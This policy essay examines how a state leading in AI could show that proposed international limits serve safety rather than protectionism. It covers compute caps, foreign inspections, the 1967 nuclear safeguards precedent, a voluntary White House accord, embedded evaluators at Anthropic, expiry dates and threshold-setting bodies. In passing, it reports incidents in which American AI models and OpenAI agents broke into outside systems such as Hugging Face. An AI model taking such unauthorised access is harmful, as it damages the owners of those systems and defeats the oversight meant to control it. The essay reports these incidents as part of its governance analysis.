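Other governments have reason to be wary of this too. China has restricted its own exports when doing so served its interests, and Fortune reports that its controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, cut supplies to other countries as well as the United States. India banned dozens of Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash. In 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use either ChatGPT, an American product, or DeepSeek, a Chinese one, on office devices.

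China also gives up little by being open while it is in second place. A country that is behind can win users from the leader by giving its models away, whatever its motives. If Chinese companies overtook American ones and still gave away their best models, other governments would learn much more about China's intentions.

### What each group would count as good faith

Chinese officials have mostly stated principles, calling for equality and mutual benefit, a central role for the United Nations and no exclusive groups. They also want Washington to stop using distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. Most of the principles would be poor tests of sincerity, because a minister could describe almost any agreement as equal or unequal. The demand about distillation is specific enough to be a better test, since observers could see whether new sanctions followed.

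Yuyuan Tantian's proposals are the closest to a practical test. If a rule required each government to report a loss of control within a fixed number of hours and set a consequence for failing to do so, each side could point to cases where the other had followed or broken it. The rule would also apply to Chinese laboratories, so China would have to accept the same exposure it asked of the United States.

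India has asked for shared technology, Brazil for rules made where every country has a vote, and African governments for infrastructure and money. An American offer could satisfy some of these states and not others. A private agreement with Beijing on equal terms would meet China's main demand but exclude Brazil. A large gift of computing power to African countries would not show China that it would be allowed to catch up.

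## Equal limits and inspections for domestic laboratories

A government that asks others to obey limits and admit inspectors can start by accepting both at home. In the earlier worked example, an equal cap separated sincere states from protectionist ones. Real rules are harder to judge because a rule can formally apply to everyone and still constrain the leading state very little. The closest historical precedent, a 1967 American offer about nuclear power, had some of this weakness.

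### Johnson's nuclear offer

By 1967 Washington and Moscow were close to agreeing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while all other members would promise not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that promise through safeguards, in which inspectors visit plants and account for nuclear material. The five countries with weapons would not have to accept safeguards.

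Many of West Germany's, Italy's and Japan's objections to the treaty were commercial. All three hoped to compete with American companies in nuclear power. They complained that inspectors would interrupt work at their plants, and that an inspector from a rival country might take industrial secrets home. American companies would face neither problem. The treaty had a sound safety purpose, but it could also have helped American exporters, much as a licensing treaty for AI could help American developers.

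President Lyndon Johnson answered these complaints on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He said that once the treaty's safeguards applied to others, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". He said the United States was not asking any country to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". The offer covered private and government plants, including power reactors and the factories that made and reprocessed their fuel. According to *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (Carter, 1978), Johnson wanted to show that safeguards would put no nation at a commercial disadvantage. Britain made a similar offer the same month.

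Unlike most costly signals, this one conveyed that the burden of inspection was small. American officials knew a great deal about running nuclear plants, and if they had expected inspectors to disrupt production or leak secrets, they would have had good reason to keep them away from American companies. Inviting the inspectors in showed that they thought the burden was bearable. They also gave up the advantage of having inspectors in German plants but not in American ones, which a protectionist government would have wanted to keep.

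The offer was not evidence of military restraint, because it excluded the plants that made material for bombs, and the treaty allowed the United States to have bombs anyway. This did little to weaken the signal, since the offer responded to a complaint about trade.

### Delay, few inspections and the allies' response

The offer took 13 years to come into effect. The treaty entered into force in 1970, but the IAEA's board did not approve the agreement on American plants until September 1976. President Jimmy Carter sent the agreement to the Senate in February 1978, and it took effect in December 1980. Carter told the Senate that Presidents Nixon and Ford had both reaffirmed the offer. The promise therefore survived two changes of party in the White House, which is some evidence that promises can withstand the type shift problem when they are easy to keep.

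The IAEA could choose from a list of more than 200 American plants, but it inspected only a handful at a time. It was short of money and had better uses for its inspectors, since a country that could legally build nuclear weapons had little reason to divert fuel from its power stations. If the agency inspected five plants out of 200, a typical American plant had a one in 40 chance of being inspected, while a similar plant in West Germany was certain to be. Most American companies never faced the inspections that their competitors had complained about, although the US government had agreed that they might have to.

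Allied governments took the offer seriously even before Johnson announced it. A once-secret history of the talks, released by the U.S. Department of State, records a meeting of NATO ambassadors on 13 September 1967. The West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, called the latest Soviet draft discriminatory but found the American draft less objectionable, partly because Washington and London were offering to accept safeguards themselves. The Italian ambassador still objected to the Soviet draft as discriminatory.

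Canada's position is better evidence that equal treatment can change a government's mind. Its representative said that Canada would reconsider its objection to one-sided safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept them on their peaceful nuclear activities. Canada did not require the same of the Soviet Union because it had concluded that the Soviets would never accept inspectors. The United States could therefore send Canada a useful signal even though the Soviet Union refused.

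West Germany and Japan took much longer to commit. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the American side of the negotiations, listed both under "Problem Countries" in its history of the period, along with Brazil. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Both ratified before the IAEA had the right to inspect any plant under Johnson's offer, so they must have been satisfied with the promise or persuaded by something else.

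Several other things could have persuaded West Germany and Japan. West Germany belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community, which already had its own inspectors. Under the final arrangements, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA checked their work. Japan insisted on terms as good as Euratom's. These concessions directly reduced the burden on German and Japanese companies, whereas Johnson's offer only promised to spread it to their American competitors. Both countries also depended on the United States for their defence. The offer probably helped by removing an embarrassing objection, but it is hard to argue that it won over either country by itself.

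For AI, the precedent suggests that a state can gain something from equal inspections even if they are late and limited. But Johnson's task was fairly easy, because his offer did not require the United States to shut a reactor or give up a weapon, and the allies judging its commercial motives trusted it with their defence. An equal limit on AI could require the United States to stop its companies from advancing, and China would judge whether it had really done so.

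### How an equal cap can lock in a lead

A common ceiling on computing power can erase all of the leading state's lead or none of it, depending on where the ceiling is and who may train up to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading state can train a model with 10 units of computing power and a follower can use 2, and that both amounts double every year without a limit. Each pair in the table shows the computing power behind the strongest model each state can train, with the leader's first.

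| Rule | Today | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 and 2 | 20 and 4 | 80 and 16 |
| Cap at 20 | 10 and 2 | 20 and 4 | 20 and 16 |
| Cap at 10 | 10 and 2 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 10 |
| Cap at 3 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Cap at 10, with licences only for existing large developers | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |

Under the last rule, developers need a licence to train with more than 2 units, and only those that have already used at least 5 can get one.

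In the first year, a cap at 20 has the same effect on the leader as no limit, so a protectionist state that planned to withdraw after a year would readily sign and be trusted for that year. The cap starts to constrain the leader in the second year and lets the follower catch up in the fourth, so staying in the treaty is much better evidence of sincerity than joining it.

A cap at 10 units, the kind assumed in the earlier worked example, stops the leader on the first day and lets the follower catch up in under three years. The version with reserved licences sets the same cap, and American officials could truthfully say that nobody may train above it. But the follower stays at 2 for as long as the rule lasts, so the leader keeps a five-to-one advantage. A protectionist government might prefer this to no treaty, since it would keep its lead without the cost of racing.

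The cap at 3 is the greatest sacrifice if the leader has to retire its larger models, but treaties often exempt what already exists. If the leader could keep using a model it had trained with 10 units while nobody could train a new one above 3, the figures would be 10 and 3 from the second year onwards. The strictest cap would then preserve more of the lead than the cap at 10. The leader could also use the 7 units of computing power left over under the cap at 3 to run more copies of its models or train several at once, unless the treaty limited those activities too. A sceptical state should therefore check the exemptions before judging how much the leader is giving up.

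These results also depend on the follower being able to get chips. If export controls slowed its growth from 100 percent a year to 20 percent, it would have only about 3.5 units after three years and would need almost nine years to reach a cap of 10. Until then, the equal cap would have nearly the same effect as the closed list. Chinese commentators made a similar but less precise complaint about Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

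The right cap depends on the level at which models become dangerous, so a lower cap is not always stronger evidence of sincerity. If models become dangerous at 15 units, a cap of 20 fails at its stated purpose, and a state that proposes it gives others reason to suspect its motives. If they become dangerous only at 25, a sincere state would also choose 20, so outsiders would learn little about its motive from the choice. Outsiders usually can't tell where the danger begins, so they will also care about who sets the cap and when it ends. Brazil, which is far below all of these caps, would learn more from the clause on licences than from the number.

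### What American developers accept today

The United States has not yet put any equal limit on its own laboratories. No federal law caps training or requires developers to admit inspectors. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it had not become law by July. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but its law does not limit how powerful their models may become.

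On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and calls for four layers of control (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

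In the first layer, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems. In the second layer, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three layers.

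The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

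The accord is weak evidence of motive because a protectionist state would lose almost nothing by signing it. Auditors would check whether a company's controls work as the company intends, but would have no say in whether it should train a larger model, so a company could pass every audit while doubling its computing power each year. A company that ignored the accord would risk only embarrassment. The accord also names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026), which leaves foreign governments with no role.

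The accord was Washington's response to a series of incidents in which American models had broken into outside systems, not an attempt to persuade other countries to accept limits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But if American diplomats later propose binding limits for everyone, other governments could ask why a moral obligation was enough for OpenAI and not for their own developers.

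### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside its offices. The evaluators would have the employee-like access that Amodei's September essay promised, so they could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its use, and talk to staff. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also admitted that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

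Anthropic itself is paying its evaluator, Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A company that pays its evaluator can also stop paying, and Anthropic seems to accept that this is a weakness.

In October, Anthropic added a team from METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants the public to be able to hold it to account but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the private evidence and tell the public what they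 conclude from it.

The first results showed that an evaluator can find much more than the public may see. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

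METR was willing to contradict Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it was less sure and called a speed-up above two plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

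This is better evidence than anything in the accord, because a company that wanted only the appearance of inspection would probably not have shown METR a private report that was less reassuring than the public one. But Anthropic is one company among several and often disagrees with the White House, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether the American government would accept limits. METR also measured how fast Anthropic was going but did not enforce a rule that made it slow down.

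### Who would have to inspect

Foreign governments have reason to doubt inspectors from the leading state, who may share its government's interests, need that government's permission to publish, or want to work with the state's companies again. METR looks independent to officials in Washington, but an official in Beijing can't easily confirm that it is. Even an honest American evaluator might think it patriotic to keep quiet about a breach that was helping the United States stay ahead.

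An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the Brazilian government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that American laboratories are obeying a cap. If they are, any inspector would confirm it 95 percent of the time. If they are cheating, Brazil thinks that an American inspector would miss it or hide it 60 percent of the time, and an international inspector only 10 percent of the time. After a clean report from the American inspector, the chance that the laboratories are obeying the cap is

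(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 0.61.

After the same report from the international inspector, it is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90.

A government's choice of inspector is also a signal, even before inspections begin. A government that planned to cheat would have much more to fear from international inspectors than from domestic ones, so its willingness to admit an international team is evidence that it does not plan to cheat.

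The IAEA shows one way to build such a team. Its inspectors come from many countries, and a state may refuse an inspector it suspects of spying. That right makes inspections easier to accept, though a state can abuse it to delay them. China and the United States could instead each send inspectors to the other's laboratories, as Washington and Moscow did with missile bases. This would suit the two governments, which are best placed to check each other, but a third country such as Brazil would have to take their word for the results. It might reasonably worry that they would overlook each other's breaches while both were comfortably ahead.

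Inspectors of any nationality would need access to models early in development. Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them. If a treaty let inspectors test only released models, a company could sell a model that obeyed the cap and keep a larger one for itself.

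Giving inspectors access also achieves little if nobody acts on their findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden and deceptive behaviour, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A leading state such as the United States could give foreign inspectors access and resources, then ignore their accurate report of a breach. A treaty would therefore also have to specify what happens when inspectors report a breach.

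Inspections are also technically difficult because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). This is a good reason to begin with rules that are easy to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure computing power with more confidence than they can judge whether a model is safe.

### What foreign inspectors would learn

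The most convincing evidence about an AI project is often also the most useful to its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about such removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. This helps readers see how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the removed evidence themselves.

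A Chinese inspector with METR's access would see the information that Anthropic removed. For a protectionist government, that would be close to handing over its lead, so accepting such an inspector would be a very strong signal. But a sincere government might also refuse, because if it thinks powerful models are dangerous, it has reason to worry about teaching more people to build them, and one careless or disloyal inspector could be enough for the information to be stolen. The strongest version of this signal may therefore be one that neither a protectionist nor a sincere government would send, like the flat payment of 11 in the earlier example.

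A narrower inspection would lose some of that strength but might actually happen. METR needed sensitive evidence because it was asking a hard question about the pace of research. An inspector checking only whether a training run stayed below 10 units does not need to see the model's design or training data. Records of which chips ran, for how long and at what load would provide most of the evidence needed. Anthropic considers even information about its computing power commercially sensitive, but a rival would gain much less from knowing how much computing power a company used than from knowing how the company used it.

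The drafters of the nuclear treaty made a similar choice. According to the U.S. Department of State history, the Soviet compromise text of September 1967 gave safeguards the "exclusive purpose" of checking that members kept their treaty obligations. American diplomats also told the allies that inspectors would review a plant's design only to make sure safeguards would work there. These limits protected companies from inspectors who might pry. They also made a refusal harder to excuse, because a government cannot easily cite trade secrets as its reason for rejecting a narrow inspection.

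A leading state could make its signal clearer by first offering narrow checks on computing power to any country that joined the treaty, and reserving deeper access for a small international team. If it refused even the narrow checks, Brazil would have good reason to think the state was using secrecy as an excuse.

### Military projects outside the rules

Johnson's offer left out plants with direct national security significance, and the agreement that followed let the United States take a plant off the list. An AI agreement would probably contain a similar exclusion, because no major power is likely to let foreigners into its most secret military laboratories. China would want the exclusion as much as the United States would.

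The military exclusion would weaken an AI signal much more than it weakened the nuclear one. Military reactors and power stations are separate plants with different purposes, but the same AI chips can serve a company one month and an army the next. A model that writes software for a bank may also be good at finding weaknesses in a rival's networks. If the cap applied only to commercial laboratories, the government could train a larger model in a classified data centre and keep its lead there. It might also hire engineers who had less work because of the cap.

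It does not take a large secret project to spoil the signal. In the earlier example, a protectionist state refused an equal cap because its lead was worth 12 and the trust of other governments only 10. If a military project preserved a share s of that lead, the cap would cost the state 12 × (1 − s), and it would accept the cap when

12 × (1 − s) < 10, or s > 1/6.

A secret project that saved more than a sixth of the lead would be enough for the protectionist state to sign. Other governments would then see both kinds of state open their commercial laboratories and would learn nothing about motive. A reasonable suspicion that a secret project exists would have the same effect on how they read the signal, even if they never found one.

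Inspectors could limit secret projects by accounting for chips rather than visiting every building. Suppose they knew that the leading state's chips could supply 10 units of computing power, and they could account for 9.5 of these in data centres they were allowed to check. A secret project could then use at most 0.5 units at a time. It could still train a large model, but it would need about 20 times as long as a project with all 10 units. The method depends on a reliable count of the chips the state has bought or made, so a government that had secretly stockpiled them for years could defeat it.

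The leading state could also declare its military data centres without opening them. Outsiders could estimate how much computing a site does from its electricity use, and the treaty could count that amount towards a national total. Generals would dislike revealing even this much. But a protectionist government relying on a large secret project would find such a declaration far harder to accept than a foreign inspection of a commercial laboratory.

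## Expiry dates and thresholds set by independent bodies

A leading state that accepts the same limit as everyone else may still control how long the limit lasts and how strict it is. It could give up some of that control by agreeing to an expiry date or by letting an independent body set the threshold. Either step should worry a government that hoped to use the rules to stay ahead, because other states could then end or change the parts that favoured it.

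### How an expiry date shifts the burden

A permanent treaty stays as it is until its members agree to change it. If the Brazilian government came to think the licensing treaty was unfair, it would have to persuade the other members to amend it, and the United States could refuse. Under a sunset clause, the United States would have to persuade the other members to renew the restriction before it lapsed, and Brazil could ask for something in return, such as a licence.

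An example with invented numbers shows why a protectionist state would dislike this. Suppose inspections and other duties impose a burden of 12 on any leading state when the treaty begins. The closed list of licences is worth 2 a year to a protectionist state, and the reduction in danger is worth 3 a year to a sincere one. If the treaty lasts 30 years, the protectionist state gains 60 and the sincere state gains 90, so both sign. If it lapses after five years, the protectionist state gains only 10 and stays out, while the sincere state gains 15 and still signs.

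An expiry date works as a signal only if renewal is in real doubt. If the protectionist state saw more than a 20 percent chance of renewal for another five years, it would expect to gain more than 12 and would sign as well. A leading state with enough allies to be sure of winning the renewal vote gives up little by agreeing to the vote.

An expiry date is good evidence of sincerity when it applies to reserved licences or restrictions on chip sales, but much weaker evidence when it applies to a cap on the leading state's own companies. Take the earlier cap at 10 units of computing power, which let a follower that started with 2 catch up. Suppose the cap lapses after five years, and both states have doubled their stock of chips every year. The leader could then train with 320 units and the follower with 64, which would immediately restore the old five-to-one advantage. A protectionist state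 might therefore welcome the expiry.

### How earlier treaties end

Most proposals to limit AI contain far more about the limits than about when to lift them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) supposes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used for training, and asks what should have to happen before they raise the cap.

Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them contains a condition that would end the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They rely on time limits and rights of withdrawal instead. The 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons had a 15-year term, which the two countries could extend five years at a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships, and any member could end it after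 about 14 years with two years' notice, as Japan did. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but a member could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States left in 2002.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer committed its members mainly to research, because they did not yet know enough to agree on limits. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

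Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI cap by four criteria, listed here in order of importance. A condition should be accurate, meaning that members meet it only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. It should leave governments some sovereignty, so that they have a way out if their view of AI changes. Members should be able to verify whether they have met it. Preferably, it should also have worked in an earlier treaty.

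| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
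| Conditions that members agree on later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed date does well on everything except accuracy, which Finke thinks matters most. The danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a rush, and lobbyists know when to press governments. If the cap instead ends after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. A period without incidents under the cap also would not show that stronger models were safe.

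Finke's final recommendation combines several of these options. The cap would run for five years. During that time the members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

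Finke bases the four-month notice period on the case of a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, that buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when the work began could be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed, and expects members to press other countries to join. Brazil could be such an outsider, and from its government's point of view, the clause would let the leading states drop their restraint as soon as another country was about to catch up.

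The plan is more attractive to China, which would be a member. No member alone could make the cap permanent, and the United States would need Chinese consent to renew it. The United States could also let the cap lapse by rejecting every condition the organisation proposed, so agreeing to the plan would commit it to little more than five years of restraint.

### The vote that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

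Sceptical states have used an expiry date to bargain with stronger ones before. The 1967 American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons for ever under a treaty whose effects nobody could foresee. The final text set an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This was weaker than a true sunset clause because the listed choices did not include ending the treaty.

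The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to make the treaty permanent. Indonesia and several other countries without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because the nuclear powers would then have to keep earning renewal by disarming. South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs a few years before, proposed a compromise in which the treaty would become permanent and the nuclear powers would accept a list of principles and closer review. The conference made the treaty permanent on 11 May without a vote.

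In return, the nuclear powers promised the non-nuclear states that they would finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, start early talks on a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, and pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The conference also strengthened the reviews that members hold every five years. To win over the Arab states, it adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

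The results were poor. Negotiators completed the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The talks on nuclear material have produced no treaty, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been created. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals substantially, though the end of the Cold War explains much of that. China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the conference's decision, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Both stopped testing the following year. They might have been more careful in 1995 if they had needed the other members' votes again.

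After 1995 there was no future date on which the nuclear powers would need the non-nuclear states' consent to extend the treaty. Non-nuclear states could still leave, but a country that left would alarm its neighbours and lose the protection it gets from their promises. Only North Korea has tried to leave. In 2017 many non-nuclear states instead negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. By Finke's count it has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

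Many non-nuclear states wanted a permanent treaty because it would also bind their neighbours, and more than a hundred governments co-sponsored a Canadian proposal to make it permanent. Since a majority already looked likely, the nuclear powers did not have to offer much. The expiry date gave the doubters some bargaining power, but they used it all in one month to get promises that carried no penalty if broken. A state such as Brazil would do better with a treaty that had to be renewed every five or ten years, and with concessions made before each renewal.

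### Letting limits lapse while the danger remains

A state that sincerely fears AI might refuse to put an expiry date on a treaty, because AI might still be dangerous when the treaty ran out. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that were still true at the expiry date, it would be reckless to let the treaty lapse because diplomats had failed to agree on an extension.

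The other members would have their own reasons to renew a restriction that addresses a real danger, because the danger threatens them too. A protectionist state could not count on this, because the others would have no reason to renew a restriction that served only the leader. A sincere state would still risk losing a restriction it needs for its safety, since some members might underestimate the danger or threaten to block renewal until they got an unrelated favour.

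A treaty could end the cap when there is evidence of safety instead of on a set date, so that the cap lasts as long as the danger does. This condition would be very hard to write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt that lasts until developers can safely build systems far smarter than humans, which could take decades. Some researchers hope for mathematical proof that a system will obey its safety requirements, but Finke notes that many developers treat this as out of reach. A protectionist state could readily accept a condition that nobody could meet, because the cap would then make its advantage permanent without the state having to say so.

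A test can also be too easy to pass. Finke describes one in which paid testers together spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the cap too soon.

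A state could set expiry dates for some measures and make others depend on evidence. Reserved licences and special restrictions on chip sales could lapse after five years whatever happened, while the common cap stayed until an agreed body found that stronger models were safe. A protectionist state would then lose the measures it valued most, while a sincere state would still have the cap, which reduced the danger. The sincere state might worry about having more developers at the frontier, but it could reduce some of that risk by holding new licensees to the same safety standards as the old ones. The arrangement depends heavily on the body that judges the evidence.

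### How the level of a threshold can favour one side

Whoever sets a limit can seek advantage through its level as much as through its duration. Most rules and proposals set the threshold by the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest allows 10,000 times as much computation for training as the lowest. Laws and government orders have generally set higher thresholds than these proposals.

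| Training threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | The lowest proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed |
| 10²⁴ | The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | The European Union's AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | California's law on frontier AI, and President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked |

The last two figures are on opposite sides of the compute used to train GPT-4, the strongest American model in late 2023. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Biden's order, which required developers to report to the government, set its threshold about five times higher, so it covered no known model. A few weeks later, the EU's negotiators chose a threshold of half the GPT-4 estimate. The European Commission said this covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European company was known to have trained a model with that much compute.

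A suspicious reader could conclude that each government had spared its own companies. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for such models that November, partly out of concern for their own start-ups. There is also an innocent explanation. The American order was aimed at future models, while the European law covered the strongest existing ones, which happened to be American. Outsiders could not tell from the numbers which explanation was right.

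A leading state can favour its own companies even with a threshold that looks neutral and applies to everyone, by choosing what the threshold measures. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A limit of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed the Chinese model and stopped the American one. Some proposals also count a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion, so a limit of 200 billion would have allowed gpt-oss-120B and stopped DeepSeek-R1.

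Scher and colleagues' own threshold, 10²⁴, is below both models. A government that proposed it would ask companies in both countries to stop training new models of that size. The researchers admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead", but the plan would still leave the leader with its better existing models.

Any fixed threshold also becomes looser over time, because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, a cap of 10 units will, after three years, allow models that would originally have needed 80, so someone has to keep lowering the cap. The EU's law lets the European Commission do this without a full vote of the European Parliament. Biden's order gave the task to the US commerce secretary. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed one proposal for a treaty's members to meet at least once a year in Geneva,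 and another, from a pair of researchers, for revisions as often as every couple of months.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a less arbitrary way to revise the threshold. An expert panel would run a broad set of ability tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less computing power than earlier models had needed. This leaves less room for bargaining, but someone must still choose the tests, and a country whose models were good at chemistry but poor at programming would have a stake in that choice.

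### What would make a body independent

If a leading state let an independent body choose the level, it would give up all these ways of favouring its own companies. In the worked example, a protectionist state refused an equal cap because it would have lost 12 and gained only 10. If it could choose the level itself, it could pick a looser cap that took only half its lead. It would then lose 6 and still gain 10, so it would sign.

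If a body chooses between the strict cap and the loose one, the protectionist state expects to lose more than 10, and so refuses, only if it thinks the chance of the strict cap is above two-thirds. It would sign if it thought that lobbying or placing friends on the board gave it even a 40 percent chance of the loose cap. A state's acceptance of a body that is only mostly independent may therefore be no evidence of its motive.

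A body's independence depends largely on its appointments and voting rules. If a 15-member board needs ten votes to change a threshold, a leading state with five reliable allies can block any change. During a deadlock, the old threshold stays in place and gets looser in effect every year. A treaty could address this by making the threshold fall by a set percentage each year unless the board votes to stop it. As with a sunset clause, whoever wanted the looser limit would have to persuade the board.

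A country's funding of an independent body can matter as much as its vote. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of mismanagement and led a campaign to dismiss him. The United States paid 22 percent of the organisation's budget and warned that it might stop. The members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not return to the post. An AI body would be safer from this kind of pressure if its members paid several years in advance, if no country paid more than a small share, and if members could dismiss its head only for reasons that a court had checked.

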